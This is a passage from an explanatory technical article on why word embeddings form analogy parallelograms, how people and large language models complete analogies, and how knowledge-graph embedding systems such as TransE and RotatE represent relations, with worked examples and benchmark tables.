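| **queen** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

This table is made of four 2 × 2 blocks. Let B be the small table for the female attribute, with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The blocks for words that agree on royalty are 1.5B, and the other two are 0.5B. So M is the small table for royalty with each entry multiplied by B, a construction called a Kronecker product. Each further attribute doubles the number of rows and columns in the same way.

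Kronecker products are convenient because their eigenvectors are products of the small tables' eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues multiply too. B has the eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (−1, 1), with eigenvalue 1. M therefore has four:

| Eigenvector (man, woman, king, queen) | What it encodes | Eigenvalue | Coordinate in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing, same for all words | 4 | 1 |
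| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | Royal | 2 | √0.5 · a₁ |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | Female | 2 | √0.5 · a₂ |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | Royal times female | 1 | 0.5 · a₁ · a₂ |

In the first three coordinates, king − man + woman is exactly queen. In the fourth, king is −0.5, man is 0.5 and woman is −0.5, which gives −1.5, while queen is 0.5. The result is therefore at a distance of 2 from queen. King and woman are both closer to it, at a distance of √3, or about 1.7, so the method would find queen only if the input words were excluded as answers.

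Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on the number of coordinates. With only the constant and the royal coordinate, king and queen have the same vector. Adding a third coordinate separates them and completes the parallelogram, but adding a fourth breaks it. In larger vocabularies, the useful coordinates may not come first. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has a relative eigenvalue of 0.72, so it enters the embedding well before the third attribute.

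### Why the logarithm helps

Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. An attribute with strength s contributes log(1 + s) if two words agree and log(1 − s) if they differ, which is the same as

½ log(1 − s²) + ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] · ab

For the two attributes in the example, this gives

PMI = −0.29 + 0.55 a₁b₁ + 0.55 a₂b₂

The attribute coordinates are now 0.74a₁ and 0.74a₂, and no term contains a₁a₂. The constant is the same for every word, so it cancels out of every offset, and king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

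The same holds for any number of attributes and any mixture of strengths. A vocabulary of 2^d words needs at most d + 1 eigenvectors to rebuild the whole PMI table. Accuracy reaches 100% once the embedding includes every attribute, and it stays there because the remaining eigenvalues are zero. Korchinski and colleagues found this plateau for log M in simulations with eight attributes. With M itself and widely varying strengths, accuracy declined at higher dimensions as product terms entered the embedding.

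### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

Real text never fits the model exactly, so Korchinski and colleagues tested the effects of damaging the table. They first added an independent random number to every entry of log M. For N words and noise with standard deviation σ, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 2σ√N, whereas an attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to N. With 10,000 words, σ = 1 and an attribute strength of 0.5, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 200 and the attribute's is about 5,500. An attribute affects every row of the table consistently, so its effects add up while random errors largely cancel. Noise becomes a problem only if the embedding has so many dimensions, around √N/σ, that it includes many noise eigenvectors.

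The second difficulty is that most combinations of attributes do not correspond to any word. Twenty binary attributes have more than a million combinations. But the attributes remain nearly uncorrelated in a random sample of the combinations if the sample has many more words than attributes. Their eigenvalues then shrink in proportion to the vocabulary and otherwise change little. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies still worked very well when they added some noise and kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which discards about 98% of the table.

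Deleting word pairs is a milder form of damage. To imitate the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the model sets the PMI to zero for every two words that differ only in one attribute, such as gender. Each word has exactly one such partner, so this changes one entry per row of the PMI matrix.

Suppose there are 256 words, one for each combination of eight binary attributes, all with strength 0.5. Before the deletion, each attribute has an eigenvalue of 140.6. Afterwards, the eigenvalue is 142.8 for gender and 138.5 for the others, and their eigenvectors do not change. The parallelograms survive because "king" and "queen" still differ in how often they occur with the other 254 words. The deletion also creates many new eigenvectors with eigenvalues of about ±2, which can degrade analogies if the embedding has enough dimensions to include them.

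Setting the PMI to zero is a smaller change than deleting sentences, which would make it minus infinity. For Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm, so no entry could fall below −4.6. If the deleted pairs had that value, the eigenvalues in the example would still move by less than 7.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google analogy questions. The results agreed with the model. Embeddings from log M were more accurate than those from M, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. Deleting the co-occurrences of a category's own word pairs reduced accuracy only slightly, except in high dimensions, where the embeddings included noisy eigenvectors.

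However, the agreement is in the shape of the curves. Korchinski and colleagues did not identify independent attributes in Wikipedia and check that the factors multiply. The deletion result also fits other explanations. Arora and colleagues, for example, treat an offset as the solution to thousands of equations, one for each word in the vocabulary, and losing a few equations would hardly change it. Robustness to deleted pairs is therefore evidence that offsets pool information from many words, but not that binary attributes are the source.

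The model also predicts almost no loss for a large vocabulary, but Chiang and colleagues found a loss of about a third for capitals. For such facts, sentences that mention both words seem to contain information that the rest of the text does not fully supply.

### The order in which training finds the patterns

Word2vec does not calculate eigenvectors. It starts from small random vectors and adjusts them step by step, so the model explains its analogies only if training ends up with the leading eigenvectors anyway. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed that a close approximation does. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler polynomial that matches it for small vectors, gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose the weights of word pairs so that every entry of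 the table counts equally. Training then amounts to factorising a table with the entries

2(M − 1) / (M + 1)

This is close to log M when M is near 1, but it stays between −2 and 2. At M = 2.25, for example, it is 0.77, while log M is 0.81. A deleted pair gets −2 instead of minus infinity, which limits the effect of the deletion. Factorising the unmodified PMI table by least squares gives much worse analogies, because the fit uses too much of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together. The advantage of logarithms therefore depends on bounding the entries for those pairs.

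From a small random start, training learns the eigenvectors one at a time, in order of their eigenvalues. The strength of each one stays close to zero, rises quickly and then levels off at λ. If its initial strength is c, this takes a time of about

(1/λ) log(λ/c)

so doubling the eigenvalue roughly halves the wait. The process continues until the embedding has used all its dimensions. On 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with 200 numbers per word, ordinary word2vec followed a similar course, though its directions mixed somewhat during training.

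The first patterns to appear were broad topics rather than attributes such as "female" or "past tense". An offset such as went − going is spread over several eigenvectors, and many of the ones for this offset concern history or change over time. Karkada and colleagues compared the offsets within each relation and found one strong shared component, close to their average, plus variation that looks like random noise. Adding dimensions first strengthens the shared component relative to the noise and later weakens it. Accuracy can stay high even as the parallelograms get worse, because words spread further apart in more dimensions and the correct answer has fewer close competitors.

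### A shared cause behind many words

The argument about deleted pairs does not need binary attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved a version for a continuous hidden variable, using the time of year as their example. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The proof has four steps:

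1. Each seasonal word i has its own time of year, tᵢ. At time t its probability is P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)], where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year.
2. Once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently. Averaging over the year then gives P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + k(tᵢ − tⱼ)], so the PMI of two words depends only on the time between them.
3. If N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, the leading eigenvalues, and the gaps between distinct ones, grow in proportion to N.
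4. Deleting every sentence that contains two months changes at most 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large N is. For a fixed number of dimensions, the effect on the embeddings therefore vanishes as N grows.

The months keep their arrangement because hundreds of other words also reflect the season. The same reasoning would apply to gender or royalty if many words besides the deleted pairs also reflect it.

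### Parallel directions in networks trained on labelled data

Product terms also determine how parallel offsets become in networks that learn from examples with two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the square-minus-circle offsets for red and blue objects. It equals (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the eigenvalue of the shape-times-colour pattern divided by that of shape. (In the embeddings from M above, ν = 1/2 for royalty, so the offsets from man to king and from woman to queen have a cosine similarity of 1/3.) They solved the whole course of training for a linear network with one hidden layer. At the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the targets, so the offsets become exactly parallel if either has no product term. Small initial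 weights can make the offsets almost parallel for a long time before their cosine similarity settles at a lower value. Greater depth makes them more parallel if the targets have less of the product term than the inputs. The nonlinear functions ReLU and erf make offsets less parallel or leave them unchanged. The exact solutions assume symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal, but small image networks showed the predicted effects of depth and initial weights.

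### Relations that do not reduce to a few attributes

Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification. It gives each word one list of attributes, so it cannot represent the separate meanings of "bank". It also leaves out attributes that form a hierarchy, such as animal, bird and sparrow. An extension lets an attribute be neutral for some words, as gender is for "table", and keeps the main structure.

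A more basic restriction is that a relation must change the same few attributes in every pair. Exact synonyms would share all their attributes, so they would have the same vector and no offset. Many-to-one relations such as city to state don't fit either, because adding the same offset to two different vectors can't give the same result. Paris and France would have to differ in the same few attributes as Tokyo and Japan and share all the others, but much of what people write about Paris concerns only Paris.

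The model does not predict which relations will qualify. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, half of the 20 BATS relations scored below 10% even on the full text. The relation between animals and their shelters scored only 3.3%, so the deletions could lower its score very little.

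## Do the analogies people make follow parallelograms?

People's analogies follow parallelograms to some extent, but the fit depends on the task. When people pick the best of a few answers or rate a supplied answer, they tend to prefer words that complete a parallelogram, at least for some relations. When they think of an answer themselves, closeness to the third word of the question predicts the full range of their answers slightly better than the parallelogram does.

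### Choosing among animals

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, tested the parallelogram on the names of 30 mammals, using vectors derived from people's judgements rather than from text. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair of mammals was, from 0 to 10. A scaling program turned the ratings into points in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, so that similar animals lay close together.

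For the question "a is to a* as b is to what?", the ideal answer is the point a* − a + b. Since there is rarely an animal exactly there, the theory gives each option xᵢ a probability that falls with its distance dᵢ from the ideal point:

p(xᵢ) = exp(−α dᵢ) / Σ_j exp(−α d_j)

The number α describes how sharply people distinguish near options from distant ones. In the first experiment, 35 students ranked four options for each of 30 questions, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to chimpanzee, cow, rabbit or sheep?" (the best answer is cow). The option closest to the ideal point received 71% of the first choices, and the most distant received less than 5%. With α = 2.9, the formula's predictions of how many students would choose each option correlated with the actual numbers at 0.93.

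The theory also implies that two questions with the same ideal point should produce the same choices. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" are one such pair. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 12 such pairs to 44 students and found that the answers mostly agreed. The deviation was still larger than chance would explain (a χ² of 109.7, where about 60 would be expected), though one comparison accounted for almost a quarter of it. The best-fitting value of α also dropped to about 1.7, so α was not a constant of the animal space.

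In a third experiment, 25 students learned about three imaginary animals only from analogies. The "bof", for example, lay between elephant and camel in Henley's space, and students answered questions such as "sheep is to cat as bof is to what?" and got feedback. Afterwards they rated how different each imaginary animal was from the 30 real ones. These ratings correlated with distance in Henley's space at 0.90 to 0.95, about as strongly as ratings for real animals. Many students described the bof as large or camel-sized.

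These are strong results for a narrow task. The students always chose from four options at well-separated distances, and the experiments did not compare the parallelogram with a simpler rule. Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not consider the model general either. They pointed out that it does not handle hierarchies well, because the word "animal" has no obvious place in a space of animals.

### Thinking of an answer

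Peterson, Chen and Griffiths reported a much broader test in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). They asked 486 people to complete analogies in their own words. The 858 questions came from three earlier collections and covered relations such as part and whole, cause and effect, and worker and tool. Each question received about 30 answers. People often disagreed, and on average the most common answer to a question made up only about half of the responses.

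Peterson and colleagues then ranked every word in the vocabularies of skip-gram and GloVe by three rules:

- **Parallelogram:** closeness to a* − a + b, as in the offset method.
- **Local similarity:** closeness to b alone, ignoring a and a*.
- **Nearest neighbour:** closeness to b if a is more similar to a* than to b, and closeness to a* otherwise.

The nearest-neighbour rule dates from a 1993 study by Sadler and Shoben, in which it predicted people's choices among names of occupations better than the parallelogram did.

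Local similarity predicted people's answers slightly better than the parallelogram did. Among the answers that the two rules ranked differently, local similarity gave the better rank to 54% with skip-gram and 57% with GloVe. The parallelogram did about as well on the most common answer to each question, but worse on the rest. Similarly, closeness accounts for much of an embedding's score on analogy benchmarks, though those use a fixed correct answer rather than the answers people give.

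Peterson and colleagues suggested that people who are rushed or confused may fall back on a related word because similarity is easier to process than a relation. If so, a parallelogram's poor fit to their answers could reflect the difficulty of the task.

### Comparing relations directly

To avoid this problem, Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the relations in two given word pairs were. They collected at least ten usable ratings for each of 6,200 comparisons and checked whether the ratings rose with the cosine similarity of the two offsets.

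The results depended heavily on the relation. Cosine similarity worked best for relations such as that between farmer and tractor, but failed completely for synonyms, for contrasts such as old and young, and for pairs such as fire and cold, where the second word names something the first is not. A measure based on the distance between the offsets did better on the last two types, but still worse than on most others. The failures for synonyms and contrasts are expected because these relations are symmetric, like marriage, and a shared offset cannot represent them well.

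Two further experiments tested whether people's judgments have properties that any fixed measure of distance between offsets must have. One is symmetry, which means that the similarity of two relations does not depend on which pair comes first. Peterson and colleagues showed 500 comparisons in both orders, with about 50 ratings for each. The order made a statistically significant difference in 75 cases, against about 25 expected by chance. People gave "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" an average rating of 4.76, but only 2.36 in the reverse order. When "angry : smile" comes first, they may see smiling and running as things that people in those states would rather avoid. If they start with "exhausted : run", they may think that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in smiling and anger.

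The other assumption is the triangle inequality, which says that if x is close to y and y is close to z, then x cannot be very far from z. Peterson and colleagues wrote 12 sets of three word pairs that they expected to violate it. One set gave these ratings:

| Analogy | Mean rating (1 to 7) | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| nurse : patient and mother : baby | 5.55 | 0.76 |
| mother : baby and frog : tadpole | 6.35 | 0.89 |
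| nurse : patient and frog : tadpole | 2.45 | 0.24 |

If similarity equals exp(−distance), a common assumption in psychology, the triangle inequality requires the third similarity to be at least the product of the other two. Here the product is 0.68, but the third similarity is only 0.24. Nine of the 12 sets showed a statistically reliable violation. The size of the violation depends on the assumed formula, and adding a large enough constant to every distance would remove it. But the pattern makes sense because a mother both cares for a baby and is its parent, so "mother : baby" can match "nurse : patient" in one way and "frog : tadpole" in another.

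A single offset can't change its meaning from one comparison to another. Peterson and colleagues note that this problem does not rule out a parallelogram model in which each word's vector depends on its context.

### Are people just bad at producing analogies?

Psychologists had long suspected that people rely on different kinds of similarity when they produce analogies and when they judge them. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, separated what brings an analogy to mind from what makes it seem sound. Superficial similarity matters more for recall, while shared structure matters more once people have both items in mind. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, therefore modelled memory search as starting with a comparison that takes little computation and ignores structure. Petersen and colleagues point out that people must search memory to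 complete an analogy, but not to choose from a list. This could explain why the parallelogram did better with Rumelhart and Abrahamson's four options than with open questions.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with large language models, which don't face the same time pressure or lapses of memory. They gave 846 of Peterson's questions to six models, asking each question ten times in each of four wordings. This produced 203,040 answers to compare with 26,265 human ones. They also recruited 390 people to rate how well the answers preserved the relation, again from 1 to 7. The raters saw only questions from the largest of the three collections, and Liu and colleagues left out answers that only one person or one model had given.

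Five of the six models gave answers that were rated higher on average than people's, but the differences were small: 0.18 points for GPT-5-mini, 0.17 for o4-mini, 0.15 for Qwen3-235B, 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.08 for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-32B did no better than people. Some of the models' answers were new. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' "shock" was rated 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", was rated 5.62.

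All three rules predicted the models' answers better than the human ones. These are the shares of answers that each rule ranked in the top 0.1% of GloVe's vocabulary, or about 2,200 words:

| Rule | Human answers (%) | Model answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78 | 86 |
| Local similarity | 84 | 89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80 | 85 |

Local similarity was therefore also the best predictor of what the models produced. This counts against the suggestion that people rely on it only because they are rushed or confused. Liu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a good answer is usually close to b anyway, as "queen" is to "king".

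For each question, Liu and colleagues calculated how much the models' answers differed from the human ones in the average rating people gave them, closeness to b, word frequency and parallelogram alignment, which they defined as cos(a* − a, x − b) for an answer x. The models' rating advantage was larger where their answers were better aligned (a standardised coefficient of 0.21) and where they used rarer words (−0.19 for frequency). It was slightly smaller where their answers were closer to b (−0.10).

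When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse. The most common answers made up 85% of the models' responses but only 64% of the human ones, so less common, weaker answers lowered people's average more. Part of this difference is artificial, because the settings for the four open models excluded their least likely words. But even among the most common answers, the better-aligned ones tended to receive higher ratings.

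Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if it does not describe how people or models come up with one. Their results support this as a general tendency but don't resolve all of Peterson's objections. The failures on synonyms and contrasts, the effects of order and the violations of the triangle inequality all came from ratings of complete analogies, so difficulty in producing answers can't explain them. Ratings are also an imperfect standard. Liu and colleagues found that raters favoured the most obvious reading of a relation. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", they preferred "author" to "subject", although a diary is also about a person.

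### Training GloVe to form better parallelograms

GloVe's training does not aim at parallelograms, so Liu and colleagues also examined what happens when its vectors fit them more closely. They collected 4,422 word pairs covering 81 types of relation, some written by hand and most suggested by the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Combining pairs of the same type gave 123,454 analogies. They removed any pair that had appeared in the human or model answers, then trained a single transformation of all GloVe vectors to bring a* − a + b closer to the fourth word. The parallelogram rule then found more of the answers that people and models had given:

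| Rank under the parallelogram rule | Human, before (%) | Human, after (%) | Models, before (%) | Models, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 13.0 |
| Top ten | 22.4 | 29.9 | 27.3 | 38.0 |

The starting figures are probably low because the ranking covered the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question, and one of those words usually comes first.

After training, local similarity still ranked the human answers higher on average, at about 17,800th against 39,300th for the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues caution that a few extreme misses dominate this average, with 1% of the human answers accounting for half of the parallelogram's figure. The parallelogram did better near the top of the list, where a prediction is useful.

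The adjusted vectors also predicted ratings better. The correlation between an answer's rating and its similarity to a* − a + b rose from 0.16 to 0.24, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. The training also supplied thousands of examples of relations like those in the test, so the gain may come partly from this extra information rather than from the parallelogram shape alone.

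Liu and colleagues found little sign that the language models used parallelograms internally. They calculated the same alignment score from the words' hidden states in every fourth layer of the four open models. When each word was presented on its own, the score predicted human ratings weakly, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. It predicted them even less well when the words appeared inside the full analogy. A model can therefore give answers that complete a parallelogram in GloVe without having a similar parallelogram in its own hidden states. However, a test based on cosine similarity could miss a parallelogram that appears only in other coordinates.

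### An alternative account of judgement

Subtraction is only one way to get a relation from two word vectors. In two experiments, Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022), in *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*, asked 189 students to arrange word pairs on a screen so that pairs with similar relations were close together. They compared the arrangements with three models based on the same word2vec embeddings. One model joined the two words' vectors end to end and so did not represent the relation, another used their offset, and the third, called BART, learned 79 relations from labelled examples. BART represents a word pair by a probability for each relation, so "friend : enemy" can count as a contrast and, to a lesser degree, as a similarity.

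BART predicted the arrangements best, both for the group and for individual students. It had the advantage of supervised training on examples from the same collection as the experiments' word pairs. Still, its success suggests that word embeddings contain relational information that people use in their judgements but a plain offset does not capture.

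## What happens when a system is built to store relations as offsets?

Word embeddings form rough parallelograms although nothing in their training rewards this. A system can also learn from a list of facts, using a training objective that favours one shared offset per relation. Such systems predict many missing facts correctly. They often succeed even on many-to-one relations, which no exact offset can represent, because the right answer only has to be nearer than the other candidates. They do badly on some hierarchies, such as the links from words to broader terms, and giving each relation a matrix as well as an offset usually helps.

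### Predicting missing facts

Knowledge graphs have many gaps. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) notes that more than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large graphs, had no recorded birthplace. Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps. The system gets a question such as "Lil Wayne, born in, ?" or "?, born in, New Orleans", scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and ranks them.

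Researchers hide some known facts during training and check how high the system ranks the hidden answer. They usually remove the other known correct answers from the ranking, so that a system isn't penalized for putting a different true answer first. Hits@10 is the share of questions for which the hidden answer is in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so it gives much more weight to first place than to lower ranks. If three answers rank 1st, 2nd and 20th, Hits@10 is 67% and the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.05)/3 = 0.52.

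### One matrix for each relation

An early system used matrices. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, gave each entity a vector and each relation a matrix W, and trained both so that Ws would land near o. A journal version followed in 2001. Minimising the squared distance between Ws and o does not work, because the distance is zero if every vector is zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore maximised

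log [exp(−‖Ws − o‖²) / Σ_v exp(−‖Ws − v‖²)]

where v runs over all entities. This pulls Ws towards the right answer and pushes it away from the others.

Their first test used the digits 0 to 9 and nine operations such as +3, with results above 9 starting again from 0. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system answered all 90 correctly, using two numbers to represent each digit. It had placed the digits around a circle, 36° apart, and represented each operation as a rotation. The matrix for +1 rotated by −108°. The matrix for +3 rotated by 36°, which is equivalent to three rotations of −108°.

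The second test used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 facts. Using three numbers to represent each person, the system got every fact right with 12 held out. It could name Colin's two aunts when both facts were missing, which required inferring from other facts what "aunt" means and where Colin belongs in the tree. Earlier neural networks typically made one or two errors with only four facts held out. On a real family tree with 49 people and 644 facts, errors increased slowly as the researchers held out more facts.

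Adding a new entity was easy. One fact about the number 10 was enough to place it correctly among the other numbers, and knowing whom a man had married was enough to place him in the real family tree. New relations were harder to add, because a matrix has many more entries than a vector. Even when each entity's vector had only two entries, the system usually needed four to six examples to learn a new operation, and relations in the real family tree required far more.

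### TransE: one offset for each relation

In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, replaced the matrix with an offset r. Their system, TransE, measures how implausible a fact is by the distance

‖s + r − o‖

"Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data" uses offsets mainly because hierarchies are common in knowledge graphs. If a family tree is drawn with each generation on its own level, a step from parent to child always goes down by the same amount. The paper also cites word2vec, where offsets had appeared by coincidence, as a reason to build the same structure in deliberately.

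A knowledge graph lists only true facts, so TransE makes false ones by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity. For a true fact (s, r, o) and a corrupted version (s′, r, o′), the loss is

[γ + ‖s + r − o‖ − ‖s′ + r − o′‖]₊

The brackets turn negative values into zero. The loss is therefore zero once the false fact's distance exceeds the true fact's by at least the margin γ, and training then does not change the vectors.

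Take the true fact (France, capital, Paris), the corrupted fact (France, capital, Tokyo) and γ = 1. For distance, use the sum of absolute differences, one of the two measures that Bordes and colleagues tried. Suppose the vectors start as in the table. France plus the offset is (0.8, 0.3), which is 0.5 from Paris and 1.3 from Tokyo, so the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives:

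| Vector | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.02, 0) | (0.62, 0.8) |
| Capital (offset) | (0.2, −0.5) | (0.02, 0) | (0.22, −0.5) |
| Paris | (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Tokyo | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.01, −0.01) | (0.59, −0.81) |

France plus the offset is now (0.84, 0.3), at distances of 0.44 and 1.36, and the loss has fallen to 0.08. TransE then rescales the entity vectors to length 1, which raises the loss to about 0.11. Without the rescaling, training could reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer. The training step changes the entity vectors as well as the offset, so a good fit is partly due to the entity vectors moving to suit the relation.

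Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on WordNet, a database of word meanings, and on two extracts from Freebase. FB15k has about 15,000 entities and 1,345 relations, and the larger extract has a million entities. The Hits@10 scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Each relation has | WordNet | FB15k | Large Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Nothing (r = 0) | 38.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| RESCAL | One matrix | 52.8 | 44.1 | – |
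| Structured Embeddings | Two matrices | 80.5 | 39.8 | 17.5 |
| TransE | One offset | 89.2 | 47.1 | 34.0 |

Comparing TransE with the unstructured model isolates the effect of the offset, which is very large on Freebase. Structured Embeddings can reproduce anything TransE does if it has one extra dimension, yet it scored lower. It also scored lower on a sample of the training facts (35.5% against 42.7%), so the extra flexibility made the model harder to train rather than causing it to overfit. TransE failed on a small dataset of kinship terms, where the three parts of a fact interact in ways that a sum of pairwise terms cannot capture.

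TransE also learned new relations from few examples. After training on most of FB15k, it reached a Hits@10 of 18% on 40 new relations with ten examples of each.

The results by type of relation show how far an offset can go beyond its exact limits. Sun and colleagues later retrained TransE on FB15k with a different loss and more difficult false facts. These are the Hits@10 scores, in percent, for predicting the subject and the object:

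| Type of relation | Subject, 2013 | Object, 2013 | Subject, retrained | Object, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 43.7 | 43.7 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| One-to-many | 65.7 | 19.7 | 97.2 | 67.1 |
| Many-to-one | 18.2 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 96.4 |
| Many-to-many | 47.2 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |

For many-to-one relations such as city to state, retrained TransE ranked the right object in the top ten 96% of the time. Predicting a particular city from its state was much harder. However, the test set, FB15k, was unusually easy for reasons unrelated to offsets.

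### Projecting, rotating and multiplying

Later systems changed the operation to remove the exact limits. TransH projects both entities before adding the offset, and TransR replaces the projection with a more general matrix specific to each relation.

RotatE takes the coordinates two at a time and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the relation. *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) writes this as multiplication by a 2 × 2 matrix for each pair:

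| | |
|---|---|
| cos θ | −sin θ |
| sin θ | cos θ |

RotatE represents every relation as a rotation, the kind of map that Paccanaro and Hinton's system found for the digits. Rotating by −θ gives the inverse relation. When a relation combines two others, as "father" combines "mother" and "husband", its angles are the sums of theirs. A symmetric relation must have angles of 0° or 180°, because applying it twice must lead back to the starting point. Sun and colleagues found these patterns in a trained model. The angles for WordNet's "similar to" were all close to 0° or 180°, and those for "broader term" and "narrower term" added up to a full turn or to zero.

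DistMult and ComplEx compute scores from products rather than distances. DistMult multiplies the matching coordinates of s, r and o and adds up the products, Σ_i s_i r_i o_i. This is the same as applying a diagonal matrix to s and taking the dot product with o, so it is still a linear map followed by a comparison. Swapping s and o does not change the score, so DistMult treats every relation as symmetric. ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers and taking the real part of Σ_i s_i r_i ō_i, where ō is o with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. With one coordinate and s = 1, r = i and o = i, the score is 1, but with s and o swapped it is −1.

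The table gives the patterns that each system can represent exactly:

| System | Score | Symmetric | Inverse | Composed | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖s + r − o‖ | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| TransH, TransR | −‖Ps + r − Po‖ | Yes | Yes | If P is shared | Yes |
| RotatE | −‖rotated s − o‖ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DistMult | Σ_i s_i r_i o_i | Always | No | No | Yes |
| ComplEx | Real part of Σ_i s_i r_i ō_i | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

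The first three patterns mostly follow a classification by Sun and colleagues, and the last column follows from the formulas. TransH and TransR can represent inverses, and can compose relations that have the same P, although Sun and colleagues list them as unable to do either. Keeping P and replacing r with −r gives the same distance with s and o swapped, which is an exact inverse. Adding the offsets of two relations with the same P composes them. RotatE and TransE both fail on many-to-one relations because rotations and translations never send two different points to the same place.

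TransE and RotatE can compose relations, but only in ways where order makes no difference, because TransE adds offsets and RotatE rotates pairs of coordinates. Both models must therefore send a person's "mother's husband" and "husband's mother" to the same point, although one is a father and the other a mother-in-law. General matrices can represent the difference because the order of matrix multiplication matters.

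These limits do not always affect benchmark results. DistMult does well on FB15k even though most relations there are not symmetric. Sun and colleagues explain that DistMult gives "Obama, nationality, USA" and "USA, nationality, Obama" the same score, but the test has no questions about the nationality of a country.

### Test questions with the answer in the training data

Toutanova and Chen found in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015) that the two standard tests were largely redundant. For 81% of the test facts in FB15k and 94% of those in the WordNet test (WN18), the training data already directly linked the same two entities. Bordes and colleagues had removed relations that Freebase marked as reversed copies, but others remained under separate names, such as "award nominee" and its inverse.

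Toutanova and Chen built a simple model that used only these direct links. It learned, for example, that people who live in a city often work there. On FB15k it reached an MRR of 0.79, against 0.63 for their own well-trained version of DistMult. To build a harder test, FB15k-237, they started from the 401 most common relations and kept only one from each group of duplicates or inverses, which left 237. They also removed test facts whose entities had any direct link in the training data. On this test, the simple model's MRR fell to 0.06, while DistMult scored 0.25. Toutanova and Chen admit that some of the links they excluded could occur in practice, so the new test may be harder than real use.

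Dettmers and colleagues measured the problem with a rule that only reverses facts. If "cat" has the broader term "feline" in the training data, the rule infers that "feline" has the narrower term "cat". It finds pairs of inverse relations automatically by checking how often they occur together. On WN18, its MRR was higher than that of any neural system in their comparison. On FB15k, it narrowly beat DistMult and their own system, ConvE, but three other neural systems did better, the best with 0.725. These are some of the MRR scores:

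| System | WN18 | FB15k | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing rule | 0.963 | 0.660 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| ConvE | 0.943 | 0.657 | 0.43 | 0.325 |
| DistMult | 0.822 | 0.654 | 0.43 | 0.241 |

Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR by removing inverse relations from the WordNet test. The rule still scores 0.35 there because symmetric relations remain. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that 212 entities in WN18RR's test data never occur in training, which leaves about 6.7% of the test facts that no system can reasonably predict.

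The early WordNet score of 89% is therefore weak evidence that an offset can represent a hierarchy. On WN18RR, TransE's Hits@10 was only about 50%.

### How much of the progress came from better training?

New systems often came with new training methods, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to the geometry. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, retrained five systems in one common framework and searched widely for good settings. The results, with the first published scores for comparison, were:

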